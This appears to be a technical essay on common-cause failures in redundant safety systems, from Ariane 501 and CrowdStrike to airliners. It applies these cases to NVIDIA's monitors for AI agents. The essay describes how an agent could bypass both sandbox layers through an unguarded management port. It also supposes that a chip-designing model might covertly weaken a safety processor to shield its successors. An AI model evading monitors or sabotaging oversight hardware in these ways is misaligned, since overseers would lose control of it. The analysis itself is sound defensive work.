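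According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the flight was normal for the first 36 seconds. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, explains that the backup unit then failed, and the active unit followed within one 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer tried to switch to the backup, which had already failed.

The shared cause was a software error in converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. Engineers had taken the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept this number small, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The calculation helped align the sensors before launch and wasn't needed in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after launch because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

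The developers had considered this type of error. They had protected four of seven similar conversions and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed those three values could never get too large.

Each unit's response turned a harmless error into a disaster. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the air tore off its boosters.

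The inquiry traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. The rule makes sense for those, because a unit with a broken component should stop and let the other take over. But a systematic fault affects both units, so both shut down. Shutting down one guidance computer was safe, but the rocket needed at least one of them working. If both had kept running despite the error, the wrong number would have gone into a calculation that was not being used.

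Physical separation did not prevent this failure. The units were separate boxes, which would have protected the flight against a cracked circuit board or a failed sensor in either one. Adding more copies would not have helped, because every copy would have failed on the same input. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the probability that a copy failed on that input was 1.

Independently written software might have saved the rocket, but a second team could have made the same assumption about the size of the number, because the requirements for the guidance units left out Ariane 5's flight path. A realistic test would have been more dependable. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

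### Four backup power trains at Forsmark

The Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden had four trains of backup power. Each had a diesel generator, a battery and an uninterruptible power supply, which keeps equipment running from the battery until the generator takes over. Each train could meet half the plant's emergency needs, so any two were enough.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that on July 25, 2006, someone opened a switch under full load in the yard outside the plant, causing a short circuit. The voltage inside the plant sagged and then rose too high. The reactor shut down as it should have, but the disturbance disabled the uninterruptible power supplies in two of the four trains.

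The diesel generators were supposed to cover such a loss. In the two affected trains, they started but didn't connect to the plant. The control system needed a speed reading to confirm that the generators were ready, and the devices that measured their speed drew power from the supplies that had just failed. Operators connected them by hand 22 minutes later. Until then, the control room lacked many of its readings, including the positions of the control rods.

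Several weaknesses coincided. *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, by KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, found that the disturbance was more severe than the design allowed for, and that the plant had not adequately tested electrical parts it replaced in 2005. The plant's owner told Modern Power Systems that the switchyard protection had not worked as specified, which made the disturbance larger, and that a design error had stopped another protective device from working.

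Separation into four trains helped, since two kept working and two were enough. But it isn't clear why those two kept working. Stockholm's technical university, KTH, wrote in its *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the power supply manufacturer's investigation had not fully explained why two of the four failed. If small differences in load or component tolerances decided which trains failed, a slightly larger disturbance might have disabled a third and left the plant with half the emergency power it needed.

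The incident also shows a limit of the simplest beta-factor calculations, which assume that a shared cause disables every channel, whereas here it disabled half. An engineer reviewing the plant's records before 2006 would have seen that each of the four trains had passed its tests separately, but no test had subjected all four to the same surge.

The authorities first rated the event level 1 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear incidents. They then raised it to level 2 because of the common-cause failure, according to a notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive of nuclear reports. Three other Swedish reactors with similar systems also closed as a precaution, according to World Nuclear News' *Forsmark under scrutiny*. The surge had not reached them because they were too far away.

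A safety processor can depend on a failing power supply, as those generators did. If it has to send a signal to stop the accelerator, the processor, the wire and the switch all need power at that moment. A switch that opens when the signal disappears avoids this problem, but it also stops the accelerator whenever the safety processor loses power. The generators could not use this approach because they had to keep equipment running.

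### Toyota's throttle and its monitoring chip

Between 2009 and 2011, US regulators investigated complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Toyota's electronic throttle used a main processor and a separate monitor chip, each with its own software, so the case became a public argument about whether a second chip had been enough.

The regulators asked NASA to look for an electronic cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) didn't find a likely one. NASA considered a software fault that would open the throttle while the main processor still managed fuel and ignition correctly, because the monitoring might not detect it. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to such a fault. They also warned that the lack of proof against the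 electronics didn't rule them out as a cause, because a system this complex can't be proved free of errors.

NASA did find one unintended connection between parts meant to be redundant. The accelerator pedal had two position sensors so that the computer could compare their readings. In one faulty pedal, a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor circuits and made the sensors partly dependent on each other. This wasn't evidence of runaway acceleration.

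In 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard the argument in a lawsuit over a 2005 Camry that had crashed and killed a passenger. Michael Barr, an embedded software expert, testified for the plaintiffs. Barr Group (2013), his company's presentation of the evidence, describes about 18 months of work with the source code, building on NASA's review.

Barr testified that one flipped bit in memory could stop the task on the main processor that calculated how far to open the throttle. The same task ran many of the checks meant to catch a bad throttle command, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open and those checks would stop too. He said the watchdog wouldn't detect the failure, because a regular timer signal kept resetting it even when the task had stopped. He also said the main memory in the 2005 Camry lacked the error correction that NASA believed it had.

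The monitor chip ran separately and should have survived all this, but according to Barr it could detect the dead task only indirectly, by comparing the state of the brake pedal with what the main processor reported. A change in the pedal would reveal that the main processor's information was out of date. A driver who was already braking when the task died might have to release the brake before the chip would react, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

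Koopman (2014), a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified for the plaintiffs, raised the further problem that both pedal signals passed through shared circuitry in the monitor chip on their way to the main processor. A fault in that circuitry could corrupt both signals inside the very chip responsible for catching such faults.

Toyota disputed the testimony. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages. Nobody showed that the bit had flipped in the car that crashed. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* had earlier judged that regulators were justified in closing their investigation. Another theory, which Belt (2012) proposed in *A Detailed Electronic Mechanism for Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, was that brief dips in the battery voltage could cause the fault,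 which would have made the power supply the shared cause.

NASA looked for a cause of the incidents drivers had reported, while Barr described how such an incident could happen and why the safeguards might miss it. They could both be right if the fault is possible but extremely rare. Estimating how rare requires knowing how often that bit flips, how often the throttle is wide open at the time, and how often the monitor chip fails to react. The public record contains none of these figures.

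The dispute is therefore weak evidence about what caused the crashes but better evidence about design. If Barr described the software correctly, putting checks in the same task as the function they guarded meant that a single failure could disable both, whether or not this ever happened on a road. A separate chip could have compared the throttle opening with the pedal position and cut the power if they disagreed, much as the German monitoring concept does, but it compared so little that its separation was of limited use.

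### The update that stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe and block other programs. This part starts early in the boot process, before most malicious software could interfere. Falcon does a job like a safety processor's, but in software and with almost no separation from the machine it protects.

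CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new detection rules the company sent out at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024 caused Windows to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers belonged to organisations that run essential services.

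According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash happened because one file defined a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input. It read past the end of its list, into memory it was not allowed to access, and crashed the operating system.

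CrowdStrike had a separate program, the Content Validator, to check new rules before release. It approved the faulty rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. A more careful check against the same definition would also have approved it. The 12 automated test cases missed the fault because they also accepted any value in the last position. CrowdStrike needed to run the new rule in the real program to catch the error, and it now does this for each new rule before release.

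The only separation came from differences between platforms. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use that file, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* confirms that the update didn't affect them. A company that ran its essential services on both Windows and Linux could have kept some of them going. Placing two Windows machines on different continents gave no such protection, because both received the file.

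The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the update.

A staged release would have separated the computers by updating them at different times. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to receive these updates. Staging delays protection for everyone in the later stages, which matters if the update responds to an attack already under way.

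Another remedy is to move the protective software out of the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a preview of a system that lets security products run like ordinary applications, so that a crash in one needn't bring down the computer. CrowdStrike had warned in its analysis that much work remained before a security product could do without a kernel driver. A monitor in the kernel can observe more and block an action immediately, but a crash in the monitor or elsewhere in the kernel can stop both the monitor and the computer.

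NVIDIA's Sentry runs on a DPU, so a crash there shouldn't crash the host processor. But if an operator sent a faulty rule to every DPU at once, the DPUs could cut off all the agents in the data centre without any DPU malfunctioning.

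## When one company designs both the accelerator and its safety processor

*NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField." Rubin is the company's GPU generation, Vera its host processor and BlueField its DPU. Schilling (2026), writing on the German site Hardwareluxx, put the objection to this arrangement in the headline, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA").

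The headline is only partly right about agent monitoring. Sentry watches an agent whose model may come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the monitor and the model often come from different companies. But Sentry is also supposed to keep working when OpenShell or the host's operating system fails, in which case one NVIDIA layer backs up another. The headline is fully right about Thor's safety island, because the island checks the chip it is part of.

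### What a common vendor makes common

Each row of this table names something that one vendor's accelerator and safety processor might share.

| Shared element | Failure it could cause on both sides | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Neither part guards a route that its authors never thought of | A hazard analysis by people who didn't write the specification |
| Licensed circuit designs | An error in a processor core makes both chips fail on the same rare operation | A core with a different origin |
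| Design and verification tools | A tool builds the same faulty circuit into both chips, or passes it in both | A different tool for one chip, or a check with an unrelated tool |
| Firmware libraries | One badly formed message crashes both | A separately written library, or a safety processor that doesn't need one |
| Signing keys | A thief signs malicious firmware that both chips accept | Separate keys with separate holders |
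| Update channel | A bad release reaches both at once | Separate servers and release dates |
| Foundry (the factory that makes the chips) | A manufacturing defect weakens both | A different factory or manufacturing process |
| Staff | One engineer's misunderstanding, or sabotage, enters both designs | Separate teams with separate managers |
| Commercial incentive | The company ships both before it has tested them properly | An assessor whom the vendor can't overrule |

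Using a second vendor separates some of the items in these rows but not others. The second company has its own staff, keys and release dates, but it may still license the same Arm core, buy design software from Synopsys or Cadence, and have its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that produces most advanced AI accelerators. A single vendor could also separate the keys, update servers and teams without outside help. Whether two chips come from the same vendor is therefore only a rough guide to what they share, and a buyer would learn more by asking about each row.

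Flaws in the specification row are the hardest to check for because they come from something the specification leaves out. Suppose the designers of an agent platform assume that an agent can reach other machines only through the DPU, and they write the rules for both the software sandbox and the DPU on that assumption. If the server's management controller has its own network port and an agent finds a way to use it, the agent can reach other machines through that port while both layers work as designed. Testing each layer against the specification won't reveal this.

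Shared tools are a risk even when the source code is correct. In 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that secretly adds a back door to the programs it translates. It also adds the same trick to new versions of itself, so nobody can find the back door by reading the source code of the programs or the compiler. Chip design relies on longer chains of tools like compilers. Deliberate tampering is probably much rarer than ordinary tool bugs, but either could affect every chip designed with the tool.

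Commercial incentive affects how many faults the company leaves in the two chips, whereas the other rows describe how faults get there. A vendor with one launch date for a whole platform has a reason to shorten testing of every part. It also has a reason to set alarm thresholds high, since customers will complain about interrupted jobs long before they notice a missed attack. If the safety processor reveals that the accelerator miscalculates, the company has to decide whether to disclose a flaw in its main product.

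### NVIDIA's platform, row by row

The processors in NVIDIA's platform share less circuit design than you might expect from a single company. According to NVIDIA, the Vera CPU has 88 of the company's own Olympus cores, whereas the BlueField-4 DPU uses Arm's Neoverse cores. Both run the Arm instruction set, but an error in how Olympus carries out an instruction wouldn't normally appear in the DPU. The GPU's arithmetic circuits differ from both.

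The engineering teams also have partly separate origins. BlueField began at Mellanox, an Israeli company whose engineers had built network chips for years before NVIDIA bought it in 2020. Outsiders can't easily judge how separate the teams are now, but NVIDIA advertises close integration, so it presumably wants its engineers to talk to each other.

The software overlaps more, since OpenShell's usual host runs Linux and so do the Arm cores on BlueField DPUs in their standard configuration. An attacker who knows of a flaw in Linux's networking code might be able to exploit it first on the host and then on the DPU. NVIDIA didn't write most of Linux, so a DPU from another company would carry the same risk if it also ran Linux. A safety processor with a much smaller operating system would avoid this risk, but it would have difficulty running the web proxy and classifiers that Sentry needs.

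In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA, including two code-signing certificates that other people soon used to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Windows still accepted drivers signed with the certificates, even though they had expired. The theft shows that a company of NVIDIA's size and skill can lose a signing key, but these weren't the keys for GPU or DPU firmware, so it doesn't show that anyone could have taken over both chips. Separate firmware keys would help only if the company stored them so that one intrusion couldn't reach them all.

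A single support portal already distributes firmware for most of the parts in a DGX server. An operator can reduce the risk from this shared update channel by updating the DPUs a week before or after the hosts. This requires no extra hardware and would have limited the damage from an event like the CrowdStrike outage.

Vellante (2026) argues in *Nvidia's scale-in play* that the security role gives NVIDIA more influence over how AI data centres operate and deepens its hold on the market. That gives NVIDIA a reason to sell Sentry widely, but also to make it work, because a public failure would hurt sales of its other products. NVIDIA also says that running Sentry on the DPU raises the number of agents a system can support by up to 20%, presumably because the host no longer has to do the security work. If so, operators have less reason to switch off Sentry than they had to switch off the GPU's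 troublesome management processor.

Smaller machines lack even the separation between chips. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the platform extends to desktop systems such as the DGX Spark. The DGX Spark has an ordinary NVIDIA network chip instead of a BlueField DPU, so the only boundary around an agent there would apparently be OpenShell software running on the same processor as the agent.

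### Open code, outside partners and a better view

NVIDIA can first answer the objection by pointing out that outsiders can read much of the code. OpenShell is open source, and so are the proxy and rule engine in Sentry's gateway. Red Hat, the Linux company, describes itself as a key contributor to OpenShell, so engineers outside NVIDIA already work on it. Outside access and contributions help with the staff and incentive rows, since an outsider can find a mistake and publish it regardless of NVIDIA's launch date.

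A flaw in open-source code can still affect every system that shares the code. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers, was in the open-source OpenSSL library for two years before anyone reported it in 2014, and it affected a large part of the web at once. NVIDIA also does not appear to have opened all of Sentry. Outsiders would most need to inspect the parts that read host memory and enforce a quarantine.

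Customers also write their own policies, so two companies with the same hardware needn't have the same gaps in their rules. But a customer who loads the same policy into both OpenShell and Sentry creates a new shared cause of failure, unrelated to NVIDIA. An address the customer forgot to block is then open at both layers. It would be better for different people to write the two sets of rules from different starting points. One group could list what the agent needs to do its job, and the other could list what the company must not lose.

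Outside companies make some of the security judgements. In March 2026, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA built protection from Falcon into OpenShell (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA develop secure-by-design AI blueprint*). NVIDIA says ServiceNow, a business-software company, offers a way to revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. Palo Alto Networks runs its security software on the DPU and sends information from Argus, NVIDIA's memory inspector, to its own threat-analysis system.

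In this last arrangement, Palo Alto's software does the analysis independently but relies on Argus for its data. If Argus fails to detect a malicious process, the software receives a clean report. Toyota's monitor chip had a similar weakness if Koopman was right that both pedal signals passed through the same circuitry. ServiceNow's control has the opposite gap, because an outside company can decide to stop an agent but NVIDIA's hardware still has to carry out the decision. Kerravala notes that products from Palo Alto, Check Point and Fortinet all run on NVIDIA's security platforms, and that a flaw in code under nearly every AI workload becomes a risk to the whole industry. A customer who buys from two of these companies for diversity should check whether both rely on the same NVIDIA component.

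The best argument for an integrated monitor is that its designers know which parts of the system to monitor. Thor's island receives error signals from inside the chip that no outside microcontroller can access. The DPU sits on the only path to the model because NVIDIA laid out the whole system. An outside supplier would have to work from published interfaces, and NVIDIA has commercial reasons not to publish everything. A monitor that shares some failures with its accelerator but can observe most of what happens may well catch more than a fully independent monitor that can observe little.

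That argument is about which faults the monitor can detect, so it doesn't answer the objection that some faults could disable the monitor too. An integrated monitor could do the detailed monitoring, while a small device from another supplier checks that the monitor is running and cuts the network or power if it isn't. The car version of Thor already works this way, with an Infineon microcontroller checking NVIDIA's safety island. NVIDIA's data-centre platform doesn't appear to include an equivalent.

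Using separate vendors is also practical in data centres. Amazon rents out servers that combine NVIDIA GPUs with Nitro cards of its own design, which handle networking and storage and isolate customers from one another. Amazon has run these cards at enormous scale. The cards don't evaluate an AI agent's actions, but they are in the right position for a second company's monitor.

### Chips that AI models help to design

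In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom introduced Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models. Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI also says that its own models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process" and that the models it serves to users are helping to improve the machines that will run future models.

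NVIDIA was using AI in chip design by 2022, when it reported that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, contained nearly 13,000 instances of arithmetic circuits that a machine-learning system had designed.

Neither company has described using AI to design a safety processor, so the following concern is an inference. If engineers use one model to help design both an accelerator and its safety processor, the same misinterpreted requirement or missed special case could end up in both designs. The model would be a coupling factor, as shared staff are, but it can contribute to far more projects than any engineer can, including projects at companies that have no contact with each other.

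Evidence from software makes this plausible. Ron and colleagues had AI agents write missile programs using many different models, and the programs still shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. Chip code resembles other code closely enough that similar results wouldn't be surprising. But engineers test chips much more heavily than students or agents tested those programs, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on circuit designs.

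The risk depends on which task the model performs. Having an AI system rearrange an adder to make it faster poses little danger, because engineers can use an equivalence checker, which proves mathematically that the new circuit computes the same function as the old one. No such check exists for turning a written requirement into a circuit, since the requirement is in English. It is probably worst to have the same model write both the circuit and its tests. If the model misunderstands what should happen when a counter overflows, it will build the same mistake into both, and the faulty circuit will pass. CrowdStrike's validator approved a faulty rule for much the same reason.

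Using a second company's model for the tests should help, but the experiments on shared errors suggest it will help less than one would hope. A more independent check would be for a person to derive by hand the expected results for the few most important functions, such as the path that cuts the power. A safety processor is small enough to make this practical. Designers could also record which model worked on which part, so that they know which chips to examine when someone discovers a model's characteristic mistake.

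A less ordinary possibility is that a model could deliberately weaken the safety processor to keep it from stopping the model's successors. No one has reported such a case. The precautions are mostly the same as for honest mistakes, but reviewers should also assume that a deliberate weakness will look innocent.

AI assistance could also make design diversity cheaper. Companies reuse the same core and firmware everywhere partly because a second design costs so much. That reason becomes weaker if a small team with good tools can produce a different safety processor in months. However, on the nine-month schedule, each generation arrives before the last one has much of a service record.

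### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Aircraft makers have dealt with these questions since the 1980s, when computers began to replace the cables between the pilot and the control surfaces, and Boeing and Airbus have answered them differently.

The Boeing 777 entered service in June 1995 with three primary flight computers. Each contains three lanes, or complete processing channels, built around different processors: an AMD 29050, an Intel 80486 and a Motorola 68040. One lane gives commands and the other two monitor it. If the Intel chip had an undiscovered error in its multiplier, the error would affect only one lane in each computer, and that lane's output would differ from the other two. A similar error came to light in 1994, while Boeing was still testing the aircraft, when a mathematician discovered that Intel's newer Pentium gave wrong answers to certain divisions.

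Boeing had also intended to have separate teams write dissimilar software. According to Boeing engineers, the teams had to ask the company so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence, and Boeing went back to a single program. In an online post, *Ada / Boeing 777*, Lockheed engineer Garlington (1996) recalls that three different compilers translated the same source code for the three processors. That protects against compiler and processor errors, but a mistake in the source code would be in all nine lanes.

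The failed plan helps explain the specification row. The teams reasonably asked Boeing to settle ambiguous requirements, but the same people answered each question, and any answer sent to every team gave them all the same interpretation. If Boeing had refused to answer, the teams might have written programs that disagreed in normal flight.

A different kind of backup covers part of the remaining risk. FlightGlobal describes four other units, called actuator control electronics, which are mainly analogue and sit between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's control surfaces. In direct mode, they pass the pilot's commands to the surfaces without going through the flight computers. The pilot loses the computers' protections but can still fly the aircraft. The flight controls also have their own power from two dedicated generators on each engine, with the aircraft's main supply as a fallback.

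Companies can also use redundancy to justify less testing. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that Boeing had promised to make its test flights with finished flight-control hardware and software. Within weeks of opening its test laboratory in 1993, it realised it couldn't, and the regulator let it fly with unfinished systems. The final version of the key software arrived 11 months late, four weeks before the first delivery. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) complained about the schedule pressure in general: "Everything else can move but the certification date." According to officials and people on the programme, Boeing's position was that the design had so many backup layers that flying with unfinished systems didn't matter. That reasoning holds for a broken wire or a dead processor, but not for a fault in the late software, because every lane ran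 it.

The 777 has had an excellent safety record, and investigators don't appear to have blamed any crash on its flight computers. But in 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth, because a software error had let its inertial reference unit use readings from an accelerometer that had already failed. Using three kinds of processor in each flight computer doesn't protect against bad data that all of them receive.

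Airbus relied more on different software and suppliers. Its A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of main flight-control computer. Thomson-CSF built one around a Motorola processor, and SFENA and Aérospatiale built the other around an Intel processor. Each computer has a command unit, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitor unit, which repeats the calculation with different software. If the two results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The aircraft therefore has four different programs for these tasks.

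The Seattle Times describes the drawbacks of this approach in the A320, where each computer has its own box and power supply. The aircraft carries many duplicate machines and thick bundles of wire, and the weight costs airlines money. Boeing moved many of the 777's other functions into a shared central computer partly to avoid that.

Even Airbus's programs share a specification. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330, which has a similar system, twice pitched down suddenly off Western Australia, seriously injuring 12 people. One of its three air-data units had sent brief false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Investigators found that the algorithm for filtering out such readings couldn't handle two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Because the algorithm was part of the specification, the command and monitor units apparently reached the same wrong result, so comparing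 their outputs didn't reveal the error. Airbus corrected the algorithm.

### Rules that make designers look for shared causes

Under a 1993 policy, the US nuclear regulator requires anyone who wants to install a digital protection system in a reactor to assume that its software will fail in every redundant channel at once, even without evidence of a shared fault. They must then analyse what would happen in each accident that the plant's safety case covers. If the failure would disable a necessary safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function, one that the same cause is unlikely to affect. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the digital system.

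The backup, which works differently from the main system, doesn't have to meet the same standard. A simpler, cheaper system of ordinary industrial quality can be enough, because it has to work only in the rare case when the main system fails. For an AI data centre, this would favour something like a relay that operators can open by hand, rather than a second DPU. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second one made from magnetic logic circuits with no software.

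In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved a broader version of the policy. Plant owners had long complained that the old rules made modern equipment too expensive to install, leaving them with ageing analogue parts. Applicants must still analyse common-cause failures, but they may now use risk estimates to show that a particular failure wouldn't matter much, and they may propose measures other than diversity if they can justify them. Risk estimates are weakest for this type of failure.

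In nuclear guidance, a 1994 method that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote for the NRC ranks ways of making equipment different. It puts fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers first, fundamentally different designs from the same manufacturer second, and different manufacturers' versions of the same design below both. On this scale, an NVIDIA monitor with its own architecture could rank above another company's chip with the same licensed core and similar firmware.

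Under ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, a developer may split a safety requirement of the strictest level, D, between two parts that each meet only level B. This can save a lot of work, but it's allowed only if the parts are sufficiently independent. The developer must demonstrate this independence with a dependent failure analysis, which looks for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one part to the other.

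The analyst starts with two parts that must not fail together and lists what could cause that, such as a shared clock, a common input, the same development tool or a mistake during repair. For each item, the analyst decides whether it could plausibly defeat the safety requirement and, if so, names a measure that prevents the failure or detects it in time. Someone then has to verify that the measure works. If a plausible cause remains, the developer can't count the parts as independent and has to develop each to the original level.

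For Thor's predecessor, the analyst would list the main chip's bootloader as a shared cause of failure, since the safety island can't start without it, and name the external microcontroller as the countermeasure. To test this, the analyst would deliberately corrupt the bootloader and check whether the microcontroller puts the machine in a safe state.

The analysis is qualitative and doesn't produce a beta factor, because engineers have no reliable general method for calculating one. The quality of the analysis depends on the analyst's imagination, which is a weakness when the analyst works for the vendor. At level D, the standard partly addresses this by requiring a reviewer who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, though the reviewer can still work for the same company.

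NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a dependent failure analysis of OpenShell and Sentry, and no rule for data centres seems to require one. A large customer could ask for one as a modest request, and the analysis could start with most of the rows in the table above.

### What a second supplier costs

If the accelerator and its safety processor come from different companies, the two companies can misunderstand how the parts should work together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a similar misunderstanding with its contractor, Lockheed Martin. Both companies' programs worked, but Lockheed Martin's gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and NASA's navigation software read it as newton-seconds. An outside safety processor needs an agreed meaning for every signal it receives from the accelerator, and someone has to keep that agreement current whenever either company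 changes its firmware. When something goes wrong, two suppliers may also take longer than a single vendor to accept responsibility, because each can blame the other.

Two different units will sometimes disagree when neither is broken. Airbus's command and monitor units run different software that gives slightly different numbers, so Airbus has to allow a margin between them. A wider margin lets a real fault grow larger before the computer disconnects. The problem is worse for agent monitors, which have no numbers to compare. If either monitor could stop an agent, adding a second company's classifier with the same false-alarm rate could double the false stops in the earlier example of a rack of Vera processors, to as many as 320 a day. Requiring both monitors to agree would cut the false stops but let through every attack that either one misses.

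A smaller supplier may also make a worse product. NVIDIA's parts run in a huge number of machines, whose owners report faults, and its engineers can test against chips that no outsider has yet received. Independence can make up for a fair amount of lower quality, but not an unlimited amount. Nobody seems to have measured real miss rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose NVIDIA's monitor misses 1% of dangerous actions because of its own faults and another 5% because of causes it shares with the main compute, for a total of 6%. An outside monitor that misses only 1% from shared causes would do equally well if its own faults made it miss another 5%. If they made it miss 8%, the total would be 9%, and the customer would have paid extra for a less safe system.

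Using a safety part from another company looks more worthwhile when the part is small. A device that checks a heartbeat and opens a switch has few signals to interpret and little firmware to maintain, and a small company can test it thoroughly. A complete alternative to Sentry would need constant updates, and its maker would need deep knowledge of NVIDIA's systems. For that larger job, a customer may gain more by involving outside people than by buying another company's chip. The customer could, for instance, hire a team to attack the platform and give another company control of one of the signing keys.

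Using a second supplier doesn't protect against errors in the specification if both suppliers work from the same one. Boeing had this problem with its software teams, and Airbus had it with its command and monitor programs, although both companies had spent heavily to make them different. An AI company that orders a monitor from another vendor will probably give that vendor its own engineers' list of dangers, so the new monitor will check for the same dangers as the old one. A buyer who can afford only one outside contribution might do better to commission a new list of dangers than a second chip.
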